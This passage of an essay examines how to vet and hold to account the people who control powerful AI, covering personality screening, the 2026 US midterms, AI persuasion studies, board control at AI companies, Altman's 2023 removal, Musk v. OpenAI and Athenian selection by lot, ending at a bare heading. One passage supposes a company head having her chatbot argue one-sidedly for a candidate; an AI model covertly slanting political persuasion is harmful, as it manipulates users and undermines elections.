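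Some other rules come close to vetting these people. A company that does classified work for the US government needs a senior manager with a security clearance, but a parent company can often place that work in a subsidiary and formally exclude its own executives from it. Clearance investigators also assess whether someone can protect secrets, not whether they should control a powerful model. US securities rules make listed companies disclose their executives' recent criminal convictions and bankruptcies. They also bar companies whose leaders have committed certain kinds of fraud from using a common method of raising private money. A founder with a clean record and no classified contracts can satisfy all these rules without being questioned.

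Vetting of US officials is uneven. The secretary of defense needs Senate confirmation, but the national security adviser does not. Agency heads choose their own chief AI officers without a Senate vote. An official can therefore greatly influence how the government uses AI without facing a hearing, although most will have needed a security clearance.

### Screening for malevolent traits

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann made the best-known proposal for testing leaders' characters in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). They argue that the personalities of dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao contributed to some of history's worst atrocities. They describe malevolence through four traits that psychologists study together: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits may be more likely to seek and win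 power, and advanced technology could let them do more lasting damage. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommend research into tests that a candidate can't cheat, which societies could later use on heads of government and company chiefs.

No existing test can reliably screen candidates for traits such as psychopathy. Most studies of these traits use questionnaires in which people rate statements about themselves, and an ambitious candidate can easily see which answers to avoid. The standard clinical measure of psychopathy, Robert Hare's checklist, is harder to fool because a trained assessor scores 20 items using an interview and records. But it was designed for prisoners, who usually have extensive records and little choice about who sees them.

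Assessors can also be biased. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid about 100 forensic experts to score the same case files and led each to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher psychopathy scores. A panel chosen by a government or a rival company might likewise favour the side that chose it, even if its members were honest.

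The link between psychopathic traits and success is weaker than the examples of dictators suggest. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) assessed 203 managers in development programmes and found that about 4% reached the usual threshold for psychopathy. Colleagues tended to rate high scorers as charismatic but poor at their jobs. The companies had picked these managers for training, so the 4% may not hold for managers in general. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined many studies and found that people with psychopathic traits were only very slightly more likely to become leaders. Most people with these traits will never try to seize a state, and someone without them might try to out of sincere conviction.

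### Whether power changes people

Even an accurate test measures people before they have the power in question. Bendahan and colleagues, in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), put people in charge of small groups and let them divide real money. Leaders could take more for themselves at a cost to the group as a whole. Leaders with more followers and more freedom to choose did this more often. In a second experiment, which measured honesty beforehand, honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

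DeCelles and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). People who felt powerful behaved more selfishly if they cared little about being moral, but less selfishly if they cared a lot. This suggests that character still matters after selection. Both studies involved stakes far smaller than control of a frontier developer, so we can't use them to predict how much a founder will change in ten years. But they are a reason to repeat an examination, as the nuclear programme does, instead of treating one pass as permanent.

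### What the errors would look like

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that 2% of candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of harmless people. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are dangerous and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The share of flagged candidates who are dangerous is

160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 14%.

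About six in seven of the people the test flags are therefore harmless. It passes 8,860 people, of whom 40 are dangerous, so the share of dangerous people falls from 2% to about 0.45%. That is a large improvement, but the test wrongly flags many harmless candidates to achieve it.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Dangerous share of those refused | Dangerous share of those passed |
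|---|---|---|
| Original example | 14% | 0.45% |
| Dangerous candidates learn to cheat, and the test catches only 40% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| The job attracts dangerous people, who make up 10% of candidates | 47% | 2.4% |
| Refusal requires flags from two independent tests | 57% | 0.74% |

A second test spares most harmless candidates from rejection but lets through more of the dangerous ones. It works this well only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if both rely on how a candidate comes across in an interview.

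These figures are a reason not to refuse people automatically on the basis of a personality test. A flag could still be a reason to look more closely, much as the ECB raises many concerns but usually resolves them without losing the candidate. For a company head, the examiner could set conditions, such as selling certain investments or giving up sole control over who receives a model. In the private-access case, a review of the head's business ties might have revealed some of the eight partners in advance, and would probably have been more useful than a personality test.

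### Political abuse

Governments have used vetting to get rid of critics. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022 because the process had been unfair. In Iran, the Guardian Council decides who may run for president, and the supreme leader directly appoints half its members. In 2021 the council allowed seven of 592 registered candidates to stand.

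Vague standards such as "character" or "loyalty" make it easier for a government in dispute with an AI company to declare its head unfit and wait for a more obedient successor. The obvious defence is to confine the grounds for refusal to documented conduct and specific conflicts of interest, with written reasons and an appeal to a court. Splitting the work among several bodies would also help, provided that none of them answered to the officials who buy the company's models. But a narrow standard will miss a dangerous person who has never broken a rule, and appeals give rich candidates a chance to wear the examiner down.

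### Founders and elected leaders

Banking regulators vet owners as well as managers. Anyone who wants to acquire a large stake in a euro-area bank needs approval, and in 2025 three would-be buyers withdrew after a negative assessment by the ECB. An AI law could similarly cover founders whom nobody appointed, by requiring approval for anyone who holds a controlling share of votes in a company whose models pass a set level of capability.

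Existing controllers would probably ask to be exempt from vetting. When the UK regime began, many bankers who already held approval moved into the new senior roles without a fresh assessment. Similarly exempting current AI founders would leave out most of the people the law was meant to cover. Refusing to approve a founder might achieve little, since a founder who resigned could keep influence through shares or a loyal successor. A regulator is more likely to enforce limits on what a founder may do alone than to force the founder out.

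The case for vetting is weakest for elected heads of government. The US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and resident in the country for 14 years, and otherwise leaves the judgment to voters. A panel that could reject candidates could protect a country from a would-be autocrat, but an autocrat who gained control of the panel could use it to choose his opponents. Requiring candidates to disclose their finances and business ties carries less of this risk, because it informs voters without letting anyone overrule them.

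## Elections, boards and shareholders

Voters can use elections to test candidates before they take power and to penalise them afterwards by removing them. Citizens elect governments, and shareholders elect the directors who appoint a company's head. Every adult citizen normally has one vote and must live under the winner. In a company, an investor with a million ordinary shares typically has a million votes, while most of the people affected by the company's products have none. Unhappy shareholders can also sell their shares, which is much easier than leaving a country.

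### When the threat of removal works

In formal models of voting, fear of losing office restrains a leader only if voters can find out what the leader did, voters have an alternative they would accept, and the leader could serve another term.

Governments tend to lose votes when the economy is weak, but the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that this holds anyone to account. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they find that American voters respond to income growth shortly before a presidential election and largely ignore the earlier years of the term. They also find that voters punish incumbents for bad luck. By their estimate, 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet. In their best-known example, sharks killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson then lost about three percentage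 points in the state's beach counties.

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged the shark result in 2018. They examined shark attacks and presidential elections over more than a century and found little sign of a general effect. The New Jersey effect also weakened when they made other reasonable choices about which places to compare. Achen and Bartels stood by their result.

The evidence for short memories is stronger, but the problem may be partly fixable. In experiments by Andrew Healy and Gabriel Lenz (2014), people intended to judge a president's whole term but relied on the final year because those figures were easier to use. When they received equally simple figures for the whole term, they considered all of it.

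Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared votes in US counties with federal disaster spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though each dollar of preparation saved an estimated $15 of later damage. Safeguards against the misuse of AI are also a form of preparation, so leaders who imposed them might gain few votes for the disasters they prevented.

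Studies of term limits suggest that leaders behave worse when they can't stand again. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) compared US governors who had equal experience but differed in whether they could seek another term. State economies grew faster under those who could, and taxes and borrowing costs were lower. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less public money than mayors who couldn't. A second-term US president can't stand again either, although the president's party can still lose the next election.

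Secrecy weakens voters' control of government AI in particular. US agencies publish yearly lists of their uses of AI, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to list theirs. Some of this secrecy is necessary because an enemy could use the details, but it means voters know least about the uses that could most help a leader stay in power. In the automated-orders case, people in the opposition region would notice that their benefits had stopped, but couldn't tell whether the cause was a software fault or an order from the head of government.

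### AI in the US elections of November 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a major national issue. The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and took seven Senate seats from the Republicans. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign about the cost of living and perceived corruption. The main AI issue in the campaign was data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

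*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. About three-quarters would oppose one in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

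Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In its writers' August poll of 1,000 adults, 48% of data center opponents planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology, but one poll can't show that opposition changed anyone's vote.

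These results also don't show what voters think of the people who control AI. When asked for their reasons, 28% of opponents mentioned the environment, 10% mentioned utility bills and 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. The public is wary of the technology, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would harm society more than it would help. But a voter who wants lower electricity prices may have no opinion about who should be able to dismiss the head of OpenAI.

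AI companies and their leaders also spent money on the elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares two political funding networks. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported during the campaign that Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million raised by one of Public First's committees.

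| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the congressional candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The win counts are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success was in a New York primary in June, where it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. He lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But Brockman, who had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected.

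Both networks then largely stayed out of contested general elections. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races, according to a count by The Intercept reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). One exception was South Carolina, where a group linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. The group spent $4.8 million according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), or $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

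Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, spent over $445 million, far more than either network. About half went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. The 2026 results suggest that money from AI leaders can decide a low-profile primary but is less effective against strong public feeling. The money may also affect what legislators do after they win, which can't be measured from election results.

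In November, voters changed who runs the congressional committees, which can demand documents and testimony from both companies and officials. No one who controls powerful AI lost their position, since neither company heads nor the president were on the ballot. According to NPR, cabinet nominees will now need some Democratic votes, so a Senate hearing will be a more serious test than it was when the president's party had a majority.

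### Whether AI can sway the voters

Campaign money lets powerful people influence the elections in which voters judge them, and control of a persuasive AI system may give them another way to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that tested how persuasive current systems are.

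In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, usually lasting about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and were paid for about eight hours of research. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI shifted it 4.6 points further. AI's lead over ordinary people was 8.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In a later experiment, AI beat professional fundraisers from a British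 canvassing firm by 5.9 points.

AI seems to persuade people better than coached debaters do mainly because it supplies more information. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

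Persuasion affected behaviour as well as opinions. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to too little to detect. The experiments also used paid volunteers who agreed to talk for several minutes, and measured support for policies, not votes for candidates.

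The effect on an election would therefore depend heavily on reach. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's chatbot discusses an election with 10% of voters and persuades 2% of them to switch from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates would change by 0.4 points. If the chatbot talked to every voter and persuaded the same share, the gap would change by 4 points, enough to decide many close elections. Conversations just before the vote would have the most influence on the result, because their effect would have little time to fade.

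A controller could use this influence without running a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build these systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, a company head could have her model make a strong case for one candidate and a dull case for a rival who wants to regulate her. Users would find this hard to spot because each sees only their own conversations. An outside tester who gave the model the same prompts for both candidates would be much more likely to notice.

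### Who can dismiss the head of an AI company

At most companies, shareholders elect the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. The leading AI companies have changed this arrangement in different ways.

| Company | Who can dismiss its head | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors |
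| Anthropic | A board of seven | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four; the founders' special share decides the vote on the other three |
| Google | The board of Alphabet, its parent company | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin have slightly more than half the votes |
| Meta | The company's board | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes |
| xAI | Its parent company, SpaceX | Shareholders, with power concentrated in Elon Musk |

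Page and Brin founded Google, and the shares they kept carry ten votes each. Sundar Pichai runs the company but can lose his job if the founders withdraw their support. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder. The board can legally dismiss him, but he can then replace it. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but he has voted them down.

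Musk's position at xAI resembles Zuckerberg's at Meta. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which he also heads, and SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

At Anthropic no single person has this much control. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their special share, so any four can decide. If the board decides by simple majority, the trust's four directors could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, without the founders' agreement. The trust has never dismissed a chief executive, so nobody knows how its power over the board would work in a conflict. The trustees also choose their own successors, so neither the public nor outside investors could remove trustees who became too friendly with management.

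The founders' power can also expire. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share lapses. The Standard reports that directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Staggered elections should protect the company from a hostile takeover, but they would also slow down shareholders who had good reason to replace the board.

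### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. The board fired him five months later. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. They had clear legal power to dismiss him without a shareholder vote.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. It appointed an interim chief executive and replaced her with another within three days. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his removal, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him,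 left the board. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who held valuable shares.

Neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on OpenAI's board. But Microsoft supplied money and computers and could hire the staff, and the company was worth little without them. The directors had the formal power to remove Altman, but that wasn't enough to make the removal work. They hadn't prepared a successor the staff would accept or explained the decision well enough to win anyone over.

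A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

One could see Altman's return as accountability working, because employees know a company better than part-time directors do and may have been right to overrule a poor decision. But they also stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI collapsed, and people outside the company had no say. A board that wants to dismiss a powerful founder would need to gather written evidence, agree on a successor and secure the company's access to computing power beforehand, then explain its decision publicly and quickly.

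Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and customers in 2023 that the same thing couldn't happen there. Amazon and Google now each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, but Mowshowitz notes that their shares don't carry ordinary votes. The trust may still face pressure from both companies, because Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, which would give them a lot of leverage in a crisis.

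### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI later wanted a more conventional structure that would make it easier to raise money. Because a nonprofit controlled the company, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. These officials supervise charities on the public's behalf. In October 2025 both agreed, with conditions, not to oppose the change.

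The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them at any time. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about important changes to its governance.

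These terms give the foundation more power over the company's head than outside shareholders have over Meta's. But when the agreements took effect, every director of the company, including Altman, also sat on the foundation's board, so the foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The agreements required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who weren't on the company's board. That helps a little, but two directors couldn't outvote the rest.

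The attorneys general of California and Delaware may be the more independent check. They can enforce OpenAI's promises, but they can't choose who leads it. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so they have gained indirect influence over OpenAI. An attorney general who neglected the agreement could lose the next election, though few people choose one for their views on corporate charters.

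### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk asked a court to remove Altman, which the board had failed to do. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he wanted both men removed from leadership, the restructuring undone and more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the sum as $150 billion.

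In May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case. California law gave Musk three years to bring a claim about a charity's purpose and two years to bring one for unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that he had known about its plans for a for-profit business since at least 2017 and had supported the idea.

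As Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports, the jury never ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

Musk was also a rival, since he had founded xAI in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Rivals can help hold powerful people to account because they have the money and motive to sue. But their aims may differ from the public's, and removing Altman would have helped xAI whether or not he had done anything wrong.

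The trial did bring out information that no vote had. The evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes, and Brockman's diaries. Altman and several other leaders testified under oath. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can therefore give the people with the power to remove a company's head information they can act on, if they are independent enough to do so.

### What a stock-market listing changes

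A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its accounts, risks and ownership, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Its filings showed outsiders much more clearly who controls the company and how much money it has committed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's promised purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year.

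The founders' and the trust's special shares leave the new shareholders very little control over the head of the company. Shareholders can sell their shares, and a fall in the price might worry employees and make it harder to raise money. But this pressure mostly follows bad financial results, not harm to outsiders.

A listing may also increase the pressure to release models sooner, since the company must report revenue every quarter and has enormous bills. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make it easier for him to keep that promise when investors object, but they would also make it harder for investors to hold him to it.

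Activist investors tried for years to bring child safety to a vote at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times reports. The activists had identified a problem that later cost all shareholders money, but they never had the votes to change the company's leadership.

### Whether the public should have a vote

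Some people argue that companies with large effects on the public should answer to a public vote. This applies the participation model to companies. If people can't avoid the power of an AI company's head any more than they can avoid a government's, it seems arbitrary to give shareholders a vote and everyone else none. Robert Dahl made a related argument in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it must also be justified in governing a firm, though he wanted to give the votes to the firm's workers.

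*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the development of AI. It calls for collective decisions at many points, from whether to build a system to which data and goals developers use to train it. The public at large could have a say, and civil society groups or regulators might represent it where the questions are too technical. The paper analyses how to combine conflicting preferences but does not propose a particular institution. Its approach also concerns what a company does more than who runs it, so a public vote on training data could leave the same person in charge.

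Deciding who would vote is hard, as Grant and Keohane's OPEC example suggests. A vote limited to Americans would exclude most users, while a worldwide vote would need identity checks and an organiser everyone trusted. Supporters can reply that national elections also exclude foreigners they affect, and that a vote by millions of citizens would still represent more people than a vote by seven founders.

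Many people might not vote. Facebook, now Meta, once let its users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of them voted. In December 2012 about 669,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, far below 1%, and 88% of them opposed the proposed changes. Facebook went ahead anyway, including with a change that abolished the voting system. A low enough threshold would have made the vote binding, but then a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative group would have decided for everyone.

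Investors may object that a public vote would discourage them from funding companies. Germany provides some evidence that shareholders can share control without reducing investment. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and removes the managers. Shareholders usually keep the final say because the chair represents them and can break a tie. In a 2021 study of a German reform, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that giving workers a third of the board seats did not reduce investment, and may have increased it. But workers know their company and depend on it, so the finding may not apply to a vote by the general public.

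The public also already has elected legislatures, which can regulate companies without choosing their managers. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer.

A legislature can consider the interests of people who never use AI, and its members can call on experts. A separate election for company heads could also let political parties capture AI companies. A governing party that won it would control both the state and the AI systems that should be able to refuse its illegal orders. Supporters can reply that legislatures are slow and that AI companies spend heavily on legislative elections. Those are good reasons to strengthen legislatures, but AI companies could spend heavily on a separate election too.

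A smaller public role avoids some of these problems. For example, a law could reserve a few board seats for people whom neither the founders nor the government appoints, and give these members full access to records and a right to report serious abuses. They couldn't dismiss the company's head on their own, but in the private-access case they could read the logs that otherwise only the head's staff can see, and tell the rest of the board about the eight accounts.

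If the public elected these directors, many voters might ask the company's own chatbot about the candidates. The law would then need to stop the company from using its models to campaign, and outside testers would need access to check that it had complied.

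## Selection by lot

Selection by lot, or sortition, means filling an office or a panel by random draw from an eligible pool. A draw has no campaign that rich or persuasive people could influence, and the people it picks owe their posts to nobody. A society can use it to choose the people who hold power, such as members of a legislature, or to choose the people who judge them, in the way many countries choose criminal juries. Classical Athens did both for well over a century, and also placed checks on the people picked.

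### How Athens filled its offices

The main description of the system is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, written in about the 320s BC and traditionally attributed to Aristotle. Only adult male citizens could take part, which excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners.

The Athenians filled nearly all their routine offices by lot, including the market inspectors, the keepers of the prison and the treasurers of Athena. They also drew lots for the Council of Five Hundred, which prepared all the business of the citizens' Assembly, taking fifty men from each of ten tribes. Officials often worked in boards of ten, so one bad draw rarely gave a whole task to the wrong person. A man could sit on the Council twice in his life but hold any other civilian office only once. The Council's president, who kept the public seal and the keys to the treasuries, served for one night and one day and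 could never serve again.

The Athenians continued to elect all military commanders, the military treasurer, the managers of the festival fund and the superintendent of springs. They elected their generals because they knew the job required expertise, according to Harris in *The Rule of Law and Military Organisation in the Greek Polis*. Generals could stand for re-election as often as they liked, which let voters keep a good one.

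The people who run a draw can corrupt it. Aristotle reports that the demes, the local districts, used to sell some of the posts assigned to them, so the city moved most of those draws up to the tribes. The procedure for drawing jurors was more elaborate. Each juror had a boxwood ticket with his name on it, which he threw into one of his tribe's ten chests. An official drew one ticket from each chest, and the men he picked hung up the other tickets in rows. The city chose these men by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results. The official then drew black and white dice to determine which jurors would serve. Each juror selected drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court, and received a staff in that court's colour. Nobody could pack a court with friends, and because the draw took place on the day of the trials, there was little time to bribe the jurors.

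### Checks before, during and after office

Before taking office, every official faced an examination called the dokimasia. Most went before a court, but the nine archons, the senior civilian magistrates, went before the Council first and then a court. The examiner asked a candidate for archon who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs were, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. After the candidate produced witnesses, the examiner asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. Then everyone voted, even if no one had accused him, in case he had bought off his accusers.

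None of these questions tested whether the candidate could do the job. Historians disagree about what the examination was for. Todd, in *The Athenian Procedure(s) of Dokimasia*, traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when James Headlam argued that the examination checked only legal qualifications and Georg Busolt saw it as a remedy for the weaknesses of selection by lot. Todd thinks the formal questions describe what it meant to be a citizen, but he also stresses that anyone was invited to accuse the candidate. The surviving speeches from these hearings are mostly about what the candidate did in 404–403 BC, when a violent oligarchy called the Thirty ruled Athens, and contain little about tombs or taxes.

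Gagliardi, in *Athenian Dokimasiai*, believes that a law passed after the Thirty fell barred men who had held office under them, while Todd doubts that such a law existed. Both regard the examination as more than a formality. Only a handful of rejections are known, among them those of Theramenes, an elected general, and Leodamas, who had drawn an archonship for 382 BC. Melissa Lane (2019), in *The Idea of Accountable Office in Ancient Greece and Beyond*, notes that Leodamas's replacement, Euandros, also met opposition, over his service under the Thirty, but passed. A rejected candidate apparently lost only that office. Too few cases are known to calculate a rejection rate and compare it with those of modern vetting.

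Ten times a year the Assembly voted on whether the officials were doing their duty. A general who lost this vote went on trial, and returned to his command if the jury acquitted him. In each tenth of the year, the Council also chose ten of its members by lot to audit officials' accounts. At any time, a private citizen could accuse an official of breaking the law.

When a term ended, the official had to give an account of it in a procedure called euthynai, which Efstathiou reconstructs in *Euthyna procedure in 4th c. Athens*. He could not leave Attica, the territory of Athens, until it was over. Ten auditors examined his finances with the help of ten advocates, all twenty chosen by lot. Officials who had handled no money had to say so in writing. The auditors then brought the accounts before a jury, and a herald invited accusations. An official convicted of theft or bribery had to pay ten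 times the amount.

A further stage covered his conduct in general. An examiner from each tribe sat with two assistants beside the statue of the tribe's hero, and anyone could hand him a written charge with a proposed penalty. The examiner passed on the charges he found convincing, and a jury made the final decision. A damaged papyrus leaves it unclear whether citizens had three or thirty days to bring a charge. Faraguna explains in *Magistrates' Accountability and Epigraphic Documents* that scholars also dispute whether the examiner could impose small fines himself.

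Juries in private lawsuits had 201 or 401 members, depending on the sum at stake, and Faraguna mentions a jury of 1,500 for the charges against Pericles over public money. Jurors did not have to account for their verdicts, and Lane cites a comedy by Aristophanes in which a juror boasts that nobody else has such power. According to *Dangerous Counsel*, some scholars reply that most people who judged others could expect to be judged themselves, because so many citizens held office at some point.

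### What the checks cost

Harsh checks can punish the wrong people. According to a court speech that Faraguna cites, the Athenians condemned ten treasurers to death for embezzlement in the mid-fifth century BC. Nine were already dead when the city discovered how the money had really gone missing, and the tenth escaped execution. Faraguna finds the speaker's account vague and probably exaggerated. Another litigant accused his opponent of blackmailing officials when they presented their accounts. Litigants had reason to lie about each other, but because the city openly invited accusations, a blackmailer could threaten to make one.

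Elected generals had even more to fear. After a sea battle in 406 BC, the Assembly judged the commanders for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors. It first voted to try each man separately, then reversed itself and condemned eight in a single vote. The Athenians executed the six who were in the city and soon regretted it, according to Xenophon, as translated in eManual Alte Geschichte's *Übersetzung Der Arginusenprozess*. Harris argues that fear of such trials affected campaigns. In Sicily, Nicias delayed a retreat partly because he expected speakers at home to accuse him of treason and bribery, and the delay helped to destroy the army.

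Athens therefore offers no evidence about selection by lot on its own. Its officials served short terms alongside colleagues, and faced constant votes on their conduct and a final audit. Many of the people who ran these checks were also chosen by lot. Selection by lot did not guarantee impartiality. Aristotle says that the power to choose plans for public buildings passed from the Council to a jury because the Council showed favouritism. Councillors and jurors were both chosen by lot, but councillors sat together for a year, so people who wanted favours had more time to influence them.

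### Drawing lawmakers

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero wants to replace elected legislatures with ones chosen by lot. He argues in *Against Elections* (2014) that on most modern policy, voters can't tell what their representatives are doing or whether it is any good. Organised interests can tell, and they have the money to help elect sympathetic candidates. An elected legislature may therefore answer mainly to the industries it regulates.

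Guerrero proposes a set of legislatures that each handle one subject, such as transport or health. Each would have 300 members, chosen by lottery from all adult citizens. Members would serve three years, with a third replaced each year. They would hear from experts and consult the public before voting. They would not need donors, because they would not run for election. A company with an interest in a legislature's subject could still try to influence members once they took their seats.

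Hélène Landemore's case rests more on equality and how groups think. She objects in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour people who are confident, well connected or well off. A random assembly would give everyone the same chance of a seat, and its members would bring more varied experience to a problem. She thinks this variety can matter more than the ability of any one member. Her assemblies would have roughly 150 to 1,000 members and would take proposals from other citizens while they worked.

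Landemore's argument about variety is stronger for some problems than for others. A group of nurses, drivers and shopkeepers will probably notice more ways in which an AI benefits system could harm people than a group of lawyers would. Their variety would help much less in deciding whether a test for secret loyalties is technically sound. Someone would have to explain the test to them, and that person would gain a lot of influence over their decision.

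### Drawing overseers

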